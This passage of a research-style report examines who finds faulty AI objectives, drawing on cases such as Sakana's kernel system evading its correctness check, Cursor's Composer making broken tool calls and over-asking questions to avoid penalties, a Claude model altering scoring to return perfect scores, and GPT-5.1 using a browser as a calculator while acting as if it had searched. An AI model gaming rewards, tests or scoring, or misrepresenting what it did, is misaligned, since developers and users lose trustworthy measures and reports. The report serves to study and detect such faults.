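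The fault is a useful comparison with the GPT-4o case because it was nearly harmless, so OpenAI had little reason to hide it or resist a fix. About four months still passed between the first word counts and the removal of the reward, probably in large part because the problem was not urgent.

With black-box access, a user could have asked the same questions with the Nerdy personality on and off and counted how often the answers mentioned goblins. But diagnosing the cause required training outputs and reward scores, which no outsider had. An embedded evaluator might have been able to compare the two if OpenAI had granted access to both.

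Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, overconfidence could spread through the same loop, but no single word would reveal it. Somebody would have to suspect it and then build a test for it.

### Sakana AI's kernel-writing system

In February 2025, outside programmers noticed and diagnosed a scoring fault that Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, had missed. The company had announced a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. It claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine learning library (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

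The system used a kind of artificial evolution, generating many kernels, keeping fast ones that passed a check for correct results, and combining and altering them to make new ones. Sakana used the score to select programs rather than to train a model, so it was not strictly a reward signal, but it was a proxy objective that served the same purpose. The target was a program that did the same work in less time. A program that skips the work runs very fast, so it will be selected if the check fails to catch it.

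Users on X soon tried the kernels. One found that Sakana's system made training three times slower, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a TechCrunch report reposted by Kowatek. Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, identified a subtle error in Sakana's code and said the company had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which "should make them stop and think." Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, also credits an outside user with examining the kernels and finding the problem.

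Sakana apologised within days. In the statement Halfacree quotes, it explained that a flaw in how the scoring code handled memory had let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases. The system had also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had made the scoring more robust and would revise its paper.

Before the announcement, the company's staff had caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and had thrown those results out. They knew the system could cheat in this kind of way and still missed another example. A speed-up of 100 times would have been very good news for a start-up, which may have made staff less likely to check the remaining results closely, though none of the published accounts show what they thought at the time.

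Access explains more about why outsiders succeeded. Sakana had published its paper and more than 17,000 kernels. Anyone with a suitable chip could run a kernel and time it, which gave outsiders an easy second way to measure the target. They could also read the scoring code. OpenAI's users had no comparable access to GPT-4o, so they could describe the flattery but not its cause. However, the people who diagnosed Sakana's fault were specialists, and at least one worked for another AI developer. An ordinary customer would have found only that the software was slow.

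Correcting the fault also involved several groups. Sakana had scored its kernels on KernelBench, a public set of 250 programming tasks. The independent evaluator METR judged about 40 of them problematic. In September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025), a paper by Sakana's own staff, reported results from a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the flawed tasks. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

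These later figures roughly fit an estimate that Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, gave Nikkei Asia soon after the mistake was discovered. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* quotes him as expecting improvements "closer to the 10% to 100% level". The later figures do not show what the February results should have been.

Sakana released a new benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes stronger checks for the original benchmark. Its list of common tricks includes kernels that do nothing while the scoring code reads an answer already in memory. The old results still need checking. For *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), another team compared its kernels with Sakana's archive and reviewed the fastest entry for each of 59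 problems. If that entry gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the team moved on to the next fastest.

### Exploits that developers found in their own systems

Developers also catch reward exploits themselves. Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its Composer model partly on how users respond to it and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two exploits the company found and fixed.

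Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model had made an invalid call. Suppose a success earned 1 point and a failure lost 1 point. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. A deliberately broken call would be discarded and score 0, which is better. Training therefore encouraged broken calls on any task the model would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

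The second exploit was harder to spot because it looked like considerate behavior. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to users' code, and Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Users often want such questions, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, so the share of responses containing edits began to fall. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

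Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking less likely to succeed, because people trying to finish a job will object. That seems right for broken tool calls but is less convincing for flattery, which many users reward. The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want, and the GPT-4o signal did not.

Anthropic has reported exploits in the system cards it publishes with new models. One involved BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure facts online. In a correction to the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported that improved checks had found nine more cases in which the model reached an answer by an unintended route. It marked them wrong, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. The change was small and affected a test score rather than a training reward, but Anthropic published the correction even though it made its own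 model look worse.

The table of contents in Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists a section on monitoring behaviour during training. hugobowne's *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, lists two cases in which the model altered a scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores. In a separate risk report on the model, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its own training, monitoring and evaluation processes.

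A developer that finds one exploit may still be unable to prevent the next. In a later post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour.

Outsiders can observe reward hacking too, by setting a model a programming task and watching whether it cheats on the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built for this purpose, recorded explicit reward hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Such a test reveals the behaviour but not which part of the training produced it. To measure how much deeper access helps, researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it.

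Developers choose which exploits to write about, and a fixed fault is more comfortable to write about than one nobody can fix. The reports above show that insiders find such faults, but they don't show how often that happens.

### Models that read user conversations

Users may encounter rare faults first, but the developer keeps records of many of their conversations, and a model can read far more of these records than any team of people could.

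*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI published in January 2026 for finding unknown misalignments. The method uses past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow the company to use their data. One of OpenAI's models searches for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. Models then group the results to reveal common problems.

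Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows without a backup. The mistake became obvious only when the user ran the code and complained. In another, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking permission to continue when it could have carried on, though any one of those questions would have passed a normal test.

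Flagged conversations can be twice as likely as others to contain a violation and still rarely contain one. If one in 100 of the other conversations contained a violation, two in 100 of the flagged ones would, and the reviewing model would have to dismiss the other 98. Better models do this more accurately. GPT-5 outperformed OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models at separating real problems from false alarms, judged against human experts' labels.

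The method searches for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, so it could miss flattery like that of the GPT-4o update, which may leave users in a better mood. The reviewing model can recognise subtle problems, including some that users do not seem to notice, but only in the conversations it examines. It also finds misbehaviour but not the reward that caused it. OpenAI's staff can look for that reward by comparing reward scores, as they did with the goblins.

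OpenAI has tried to do this kind of review before launch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take the beginnings of real conversations and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A model then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

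Williams and colleagues found that the method would have caught "calculator hacking" before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. That model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They class this as reward hacking, but do not trace it to a particular reward. The test was retrospective and concerned a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might remove.

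Outsiders can use a weaker version of the same method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. With the public data, the method picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers have better data, but the advantage is smaller than one might expect.

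Neither version will reliably catch very rare failures, which users will probably still meet first.

The table sorts the cases by who handled each stage.

| Case | Noticing | Diagnosis | Publication | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | OpenAI's testers before launch; users afterwards | OpenAI | Users published the symptom; OpenAI published the cause | OpenAI, partly in April 2025 and further with GPT-5 |
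| Creature words in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Users and OpenAI's staff | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, from March 2026 |
| Sakana's kernel scoring | Outside programmers, though staff had caught an earlier exploit | Outside programmers | Outside programmers, then Sakana | Sakana and the benchmark's builders |
| Composer's broken tool calls and excess questions | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor |
| Unintended solutions on BrowseComp | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic corrected the scores |
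| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | OpenAI identified the behaviour but reported no specific training cause | OpenAI | Incomplete; the behaviour was still present in GPT-5.4 |

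## Counting who finds failures and what the counts miss

Insiders and outsiders do not publish equally often. An invented example shows how much this can distort a collection of published cases.

Suppose developers build 100 systems with faulty objectives. Their staff catch 80 of the faults and publish four. Outsiders catch ten of the remaining 20 and publish all ten. Nobody finds the last ten. A researcher who collects every public case will have 14, of which outsiders found ten, or 71%. But staff made 80 of the 90 discoveries, or 89%.

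The next table changes only the share of their discoveries that developers publish.

| Share that developers publish | Public cases from insiders | Public cases from outsiders | Outsiders' share of public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 5% | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| 12.5% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 20% |

Insiders make 89% of the discoveries in every row. More generally, if each ratio compares outsiders with insiders,

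ratio in public cases = ratio in all discoveries × ratio of publication rates

In the original example, outsiders find one fault for every eight that insiders find, but they are 20 times as likely to publish each one, so they account for 2.5 public cases for each one from insiders, or 71% of the total. From that public ratio alone, a reader can work out that insiders found more faults overall if they were less than 40% as likely as outsiders to publish what they found.

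The same 14 public cases could also come from a much worse situation. Suppose staff find only eight of the 100 faults and publish four, while outsiders again find and publish ten. The public record looks the same, but staff have now made only 44% of the discoveries and 82 faults remain undiscovered.

The result also depends on which faults are counted. If developers catch all 80 of theirs before launch, those faults never reach users, and outsiders make every discovery among the faults that do. Outsiders could therefore find most of the bad proxies in launched systems without finding most of those in all the systems developers build.

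### What AI incident databases contain

Three public databases collect reports of harm involving AI: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged the three, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories about the same event.

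Incident databases don't show how many faults developers caught privately. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that they contain only what somebody has publicly reported or voluntarily submitted. Engineers who correct a reward signal before launch usually don't report the fault publicly or submit it to a database.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents that the AIID held in March 2025, along with 4,743 linked reports. They warn that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, that only a small fraction of the incidents in the press reach the database, and that almost all the reports are in English. Most contributors have submitted only one report, but a handful, including current and former editors, have submitted hundreds. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound,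 and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors.

Richards and colleagues also looked at how developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) respond to incidents. The AIID's editors began tagging official responses in 2023, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong, and by March 2025 had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues judged that 97% of these reports did not meet the database's own definition, which requires a public, official response from an organisation allegedly responsible. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. In others, a spokesperson had answered a journalist, often by blaming someone else. The developer of a sepsis model, for example, pointed out that hospitals could adjust it.

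Only five reports were official and proactive. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Even these five included little about what the organisation had learned or would change.

The lack of a response from the developer is weak evidence about who found the fault first, though. The developer may have found it before anyone else and said nothing, as Amazon did with its recruiting model. An official response is no better as evidence if it doesn't include when staff first noticed the problem.

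Companies listed in the United States have a separate duty to tell investors about material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved made before and after them. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in either period. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. In one case the filings missed, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. A faulty ranking objective can do diffuse harm like this without hurting the company in a way that investors would notice.

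Allmendinger and colleagues started from incidents that were already public and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of them in their filings. The developers' publication rate in the invented example is the share of insiders' discoveries that become public, so this figure can't be used for it.

Changes in the counts over time are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that a raw count mixes how often people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. They searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. Two entries matched for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

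Six of the 2025 entries described individual people and three reported safety tests, so nearly all of the estimate probably comes from three broader entries, one of which is based on OpenAI's statement about how many users were affected. Journalists can find individual tragedies, but a developer can estimate a total across its users. A database that counts each entry once gives an individual death and a company-wide estimate the same weight.

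### The missing field for the discoverer

None of these studies of AI incidents records who discovered each failure. Allmendinger and colleagues labelled the type of risk, who suffered, where the harm arose and which company provided or deployed the system. Jiao, Chen and colleagues came closer in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, all drawn from voluntary repositories that gather press, legal and advocacy reports. They did not code whether each case surfaced through journalism, a regulatory filing, a platform's report or a school complaint, and they recommend that future versions do so. They add that if investigative journalism turned out to be the main source, society would be depending on a small number of specialised reporters.

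Recording the channel would help, but the channel can differ from the discoverer, as it did for Amazon's recruiting model. A more useful record would have a separate field for each of the four stages of discovery, with "unknown" as an option.

The database would also need a field for the cause. Jiao and colleagues gave each incident one main failure mode, most often violations of contextual norms (398 incidents), malicious use (228) or failure to comply with rules (227). These categories don't separate faulty objectives from other unsuitable uses of AI. For example, the collection includes TikTok's promotion of suicide content to vulnerable teenagers, which may well involve a faulty engagement objective. Even with the existing categories, two coders agreed on failure modes only well enough for tentative conclusions. Incidents like the TikTok case are also likely to be under-represented, because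 dependence and gradual persuasion build up privately and seldom produce a single reportable event.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classified responses to incidents using the first article linked to each of 9,705 database entries. Such articles may not show who discovered a failure, because the first article in a database may not be the first one published, and a journalist may not name the employee or customer who supplied the story.

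The closest thing to a count of who finds failures comes from cloud services that run generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that people, rather than automated monitors, raised 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. So automated checks miss more when a product is new. But the 38.3% includes reports from both engineers and customers, so it can't be divided between insiders and outsiders. A service monitor also wouldn't be expected to raise an alarm when a system is running normally but pursuing the wrong objective.

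New reporting laws may not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine those reports or share them with the public. California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most severe events, and it doesn't provide for public disclosure either. As of May 2026, the only other such law was New York's, which takes effect in 2027. Regulators could eventually have much better data than researchers do, but it would still leave out bad proxies that staff fix before a serious incident occurs.

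### Who exposes corporate fraud

Researchers have measured discovery much more carefully for corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, which law firms file almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, and removed cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million.

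For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify whose actions first led to its exposure. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, who is widely known as the Enron whistleblower. At least two people coded each case independently, and the researchers coded the cases again a year later.

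The table gives the paper's counts, with shares of all 216 cases calculated from them. In the paper, "external" means everyone except the company's management and board. Short sellers are investors who profit when a share price falls.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share of all cases | Share of external cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management or board ("internal governance") | 64 | 29.6% | – |
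| Employees | 26 | 12.0% | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 10.2% | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 9.3% | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other public bodies | 20 | 9.3% | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| SEC | 10 | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 7.9% | 11.2% |

The detailed counts come from Dyck, Morse and Zingales's October 2009 manuscript, whose abstract closely matches the published article's. Their earlier working paper gave 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for media and auditors, and 6% for the SEC. The later figures are preferable, and they also fit the 2010 summary of the article that the three wrote for a Harvard law forum, which put the SEC and shareholder lawsuits together at 10% of external cases.

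Dyck and colleagues classify employees as external, but under the definition used here for AI developers, employees are insiders. Reclassifying them gives insiders 90 of the 216 cases (42%) and outsiders 126 (58%). Auditors still count as outsiders, although the company pays them.

The totals also depend on how credit is assigned in individual cases. Dyck and colleagues credited short sellers when short selling had been unusually heavy before a fraud emerged, which lowered the share for management and boards from 34% to 30%. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the media would get the credit, so the figure for employees may be too low.

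Outsiders exposed 1.4 frauds in this record for every one that insiders exposed. A lead that small could easily arise even if insiders found more frauds, because some discoveries never become public. By the earlier formula, insiders would have found more overall if their discoveries became public less than about 71% as often as outsiders' did.

The authors considered that kind of distortion likely. Their data leave out frauds that nobody caught and frauds caught before the public heard of them. They called the internal share "undoubtedly a vast under-estimate" of what companies prevent and correct themselves, so they drew no conclusion about how well internal controls work and left the 64 internal cases out of most of their analysis.

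### Access, rewards and the cost of speaking up

Among the 152 external cases, Dyck and colleagues tested which kinds of people tended to expose a fraud. People without ready access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose it. A financial reward raised the likelihood by 23 points, and a possible career benefit by 11.5.

When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the effect of access was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the media's share of external cases rose from 13% to 24%. They infer that the difficulty of gathering information is a barrier mainly in smaller cases. A reporter will spend months on a potential Enron but not on a minor irregularity at an obscure firm. If the same holds for AI, journalists and academics will be better at finding failures in Facebook's ranking than in a scheduling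 tool used by a few dozen employers.

The evidence on rewards comes largely from health care. The US government pays for much of the country's health care, and a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the externally exposed frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for regulation and the typical number of management layers in each industry. Frivolous lawsuits were no more common in health care, which weakens the objection that rewards mostly encourage false accusations.

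Most others were worse off for speaking up. Of the 16 auditors who exposed a client's fraud, half lost the account within about a year. Auditors lost about 15% of accounts when another outsider exposed the fraud, and large companies in general changed auditors about 5% of the time. Sixteen is a small sample, but the difference is large. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said that they were fired, resigned under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Journalists who exposed fraud, however, did somewhat better than colleagues in similar jobs.

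These comparisons can't isolate the effect of an auditor's pay, since companies where auditors speak up may differ in other ways, but experiments can vary payment directly. Formal responsibility may also matter. After a new American standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud in October 2002, their share of external cases rose from 6% to 24%. The standard came soon after the Enron scandal, when every auditor had new reasons to be careful, so it may not explain the whole increase.

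### Estimating the frauds that stayed hidden

The collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, later let the same researchers estimate how much fraud never becomes public. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen. After November 2001 these companies had to find new auditors, while journalists, investors and short sellers looked at them with suspicion. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares how often frauds that had begun before then came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies.

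Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, d the chance that a fraud comes to light under ordinary scrutiny, and h the chance under heightened scrutiny. Then

frauds revealed at other companies / frauds revealed at former Andersen clients = (f × d) / (f × h) = d / h

If heightened scrutiny exposed every fraud, h would be 1 and the ratio would equal d, the ordinary detection rate. If it missed some, d would be lower than the ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3 in 100 ordinary companies and 9 in 100 former Andersen clients had a fraud exposed. The ratio is one-third, so d is at most about 33%. If the extra scrutiny caught only 80% of frauds, d would be about 27%.

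The best estimate of the ratio was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so at most about one-third of frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate varies with the definition of fraud, from 0.29 for securities fraud detected by auditors to 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took enforcement action over accounting.

The f's cancel only if Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. That sounds doubtful given the firm's reputation, but Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no difference between Andersen's clients and similar companies in how often they had to correct their accounts. If Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud, the ratio would be too low and ordinary detection would be better than it appears.

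Nobody has run an equivalent test on faulty AI objectives. It would require an event that exposed one group of systems to close inspection for reasons unrelated to their quality. For instance, if a vendor went bankrupt and all its customers had its models examined, researchers could compare the faults found with those that had surfaced in similar vendors' models.

### Why a bad proxy is not like a fraud

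When executives falsify accounts, at least one insider knows from the start, but a bad proxy is usually not deliberate, and nobody at the developer may know that it is faulty. This difference is a little blurred in these data, because the lawsuits ended in settlements and some of the "frauds" may have been negligence or honest mistakes. Nobody at the maker of the health-cost algorithm seems to have known about its fault, so staff would have had nothing to report even if there had been a reward for whistleblowers. Such a reward might have made a difference at Facebook, where employees had already diagnosed the problem.

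The lack of intent could make harmful proxies easier or harder to discover. A team with nothing to hide has no reason to falsify records or obstruct an auditor, and may be glad to fix a mistake if the fix is easy. But an honest team that chose the wrong label also leaves none of the signs of concealment, such as altered documents, that a fraud investigator can look for.

Fraud also does its damage where people are watching for it. In the 2010 study, share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around a revelation, and lawsuits followed, which let the researchers assemble a nearly complete list of large public cases. A patient whom a risk score wrongly ranks below the cutoff for extra care may never learn that the score exists. No market price falls, and no law firm has an automatic reason to file a claim. The share of faulty proxies that are discovered could therefore be well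 below one-third. It could also be higher, if developers routinely catch them in testing, and we can't tell which from existing counts.

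## Interviews and surveys of development teams

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who build AI systems, and have occasionally worked alongside them, to find out what happens inside a team that has chosen a bad objective. Counts of public failures can't show this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" covers work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, so only some of the studies bear directly on the choice of objective.

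Most of this evidence is what practitioners say about their own work. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. More than 120 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. That is a count of papers, not companies, and it can include papers in which only a few interviewees raised the problem.

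The early studies support the idea that outsiders often noticed harm first. Deng and colleagues cite studies, including one by Holstein and colleagues from 2019, in which teams reacted to outside reports of bias instead of looking for disparities themselves. Metcalf and colleagues found the same year that some companies had told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". The 26 practitioners Vaast interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 said the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But Deng and colleagues found that greater awareness often came without the training or support to act on it.

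### How a goal becomes a label

The most direct evidence partly contradicts the idea that teams miss bad objectives because they choose them early and then treat them as given. It comes from *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), which drew on six months of fieldwork, including more than 50 interviews, at a large American e-commerce company where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist in 2017.

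One of the company's subsidiaries, CarCorp (a pseudonym), sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp wanted better leads. Staff agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would finance, so they planned to predict each dealer's decisions. But few dealers shared those decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about 10% of leads, and only as ranges. Business analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed, so the task became predicting who was above 500. The data scientist's best models did slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project.

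CarCorp's objective therefore changed several times, mainly because of the data it had. The changes also affected who would benefit. Under the first plan, most applicants had some chance of reaching a dealer willing to lend to them. Under the last plan, CarCorp would have recommended only people it predicted would score above 500, even if dealers had financed others in the past. Passi and Barocas report that staff did not explicitly debate the ethical implications.

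A business analyst later explained the failure in terms of how hard it was to separate people with different kinds of bad credit. He no longer talked about the quality of leads. The researchers observed a team coming to define its problem by the proxy, though only in one company and for a system that never launched.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar flexibility. In late 2023 they interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in health care for about an hour each, asking about past projects and then setting a hypothetical task. Participants often tolerated a label that captured the target imperfectly, but several had firm minimums for accuracy. One used an AUC of 70% to decide whether a project should go ahead.

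Another participant set out to predict complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict and switched to kidney disease. The kidney label was closely related to some of the model's inputs, so it was unclear whether the model had found a real predictive signal. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and said the uncertainty would matter more in a clinic.

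A minimum for accuracy can favour a biased label. Suppose a model's inputs explain 1 unit of the variation in the target and leave 3 units unexplained. A model trained on the target itself explains a quarter of the variation, or 25%. Now suppose a proxy equals the target plus a systematic error that the inputs reveal completely. If that error adds 2 units of variation and is unrelated to the target, a model trained on the proxy explains

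(1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 50%

A team that requires 40% would reject the target and accept the proxy. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Guerdan and colleagues did not measure how often it happens.

Both studies cover the period when teams were still choosing objectives, so they can't show how readily teams reconsider an objective after launch. There are reasons to expect teams to be reluctant. Guerdan and colleagues note that most software tools for data scientists help only once the team has chosen a label. Deng and colleagues found repeated calls for companies to document early choices, such as how a team formulated the problem. Without that record, someone who inherits a model may not know that its label was a compromise.

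### Familiar numbers and awkward evidence

People may also hesitate to question a metric if their employer judges them by it. This is plausible and fits Facebook's response to its internal researchers, whose proposed fixes had to preserve the engagement score they were questioning, but none of the practitioner studies discussed here tests it directly. There is some evidence that measuring staff differently changes what they do. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies assessed some employees partly on good documentation, and those employees then kept up this laborious work.

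Interviewees report that colleagues discount evidence that conflicts with a familiar number. One participant interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues tried to measure students' engagement with a model that combined several outcomes. Software engineers and product managers distrusted the model when its results contradicted their beliefs about new features. The participant thought the combined measure had advantages but went back to a single outcome that colleagues regarded as "hard data".

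Unlike OpenAI's expert testers, who had only a feeling that GPT-4o was off, the education data scientist had numbers and still lost the argument. A warning may therefore need to be easy to explain as well as quantified, though one person's account is weak evidence for a general rule.

Giving teams more metrics does not necessarily help. In one of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists putting too much trust in charts meant to explain a model and using them to rationalise suspicious behaviour. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair.

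### Split responsibility

Passi and Barocas directly observed a division of work at CarCorp in which managers set the goal, data scientists built the model, and dealers saw who got a loan. The dealers had little reason to send that information back, so the company lacked the data that would have been most useful for judging the quality of its leads.

Practitioners describe a similar problem with AI products assembled from several companies' components. Deng and colleagues cite interviews by Cobbe and colleagues (2023), who use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see. The developer of a general-purpose model may lack data on how people use a product built on it. The product's maker may have that data but know little about the model's design. If a faulty reward does harm only in that product, both companies may lack the information needed to diagnose it.

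People who label training data may notice that their instructions are biased, but practitioners report that labelers often have no good way to say so. Many labelers work for contractors under tight deadlines and have little direct contact with the AI team.

Responsibility can be split within a single team too. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) or worked closely with it. They included company staff, contractors and five university researchers. One interviewee tested a social media platform's comment-writing bot in a team of four that divided up a list of sensitive keywords. The tester said the team discussed only the assigned words and no broader goal. Such a team can check thoroughly for the listed words without anyone asking whether the list is a good proxy for harmful comments.

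Companies can now give development work to teams of AI agents, which may also neglect shared responsibilities. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, while the gaps for two less capable models were only about 1 and 5 points. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, discover the harm or try to fix it. Across the models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained less of the gap in a second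 task, which involved recommending news. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead and give the whole team a written safety specification. The experiment used only Anthropic's models. Because the agents knew the safety goal from the start, it shows how a team can neglect a known target but provides little evidence about how one overlooks a bad proxy.

### Testers with similar blind spots

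A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults suggested by that training, which makes them less creative. This is an outsider's account of how insiders work. An outside expert on a government project said a manager had told the testers to avoid attacks already documented online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed them. If the assumption was wrong, known faults could have gone unchecked.

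Consulting specialists does not always give developers the user's point of view. One company building a therapy chatbot asked psychologists to help train it. The psychologists' standard questionnaires worked in clinics, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them, so the company had to shorten the questionnaires.

Surveys show that developers and the public can have different priorities. In a 2022 study cited by Deng and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans. The practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public leaned more towards safety and privacy. Such differences may cause developers to miss particular faults, but this is an inference.

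Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that internal evaluation can't close the gap between what AI systems do and what developers have shown to be safe. They say internal testers are mostly adult technical staff who look for the failures they can imagine. A security researcher may recognise manipulation in a message that a child would take as ordinary conversation. Williams and Scurrell also argue that companies design tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and that pre-launch tests can't detect dependence that builds up over months.

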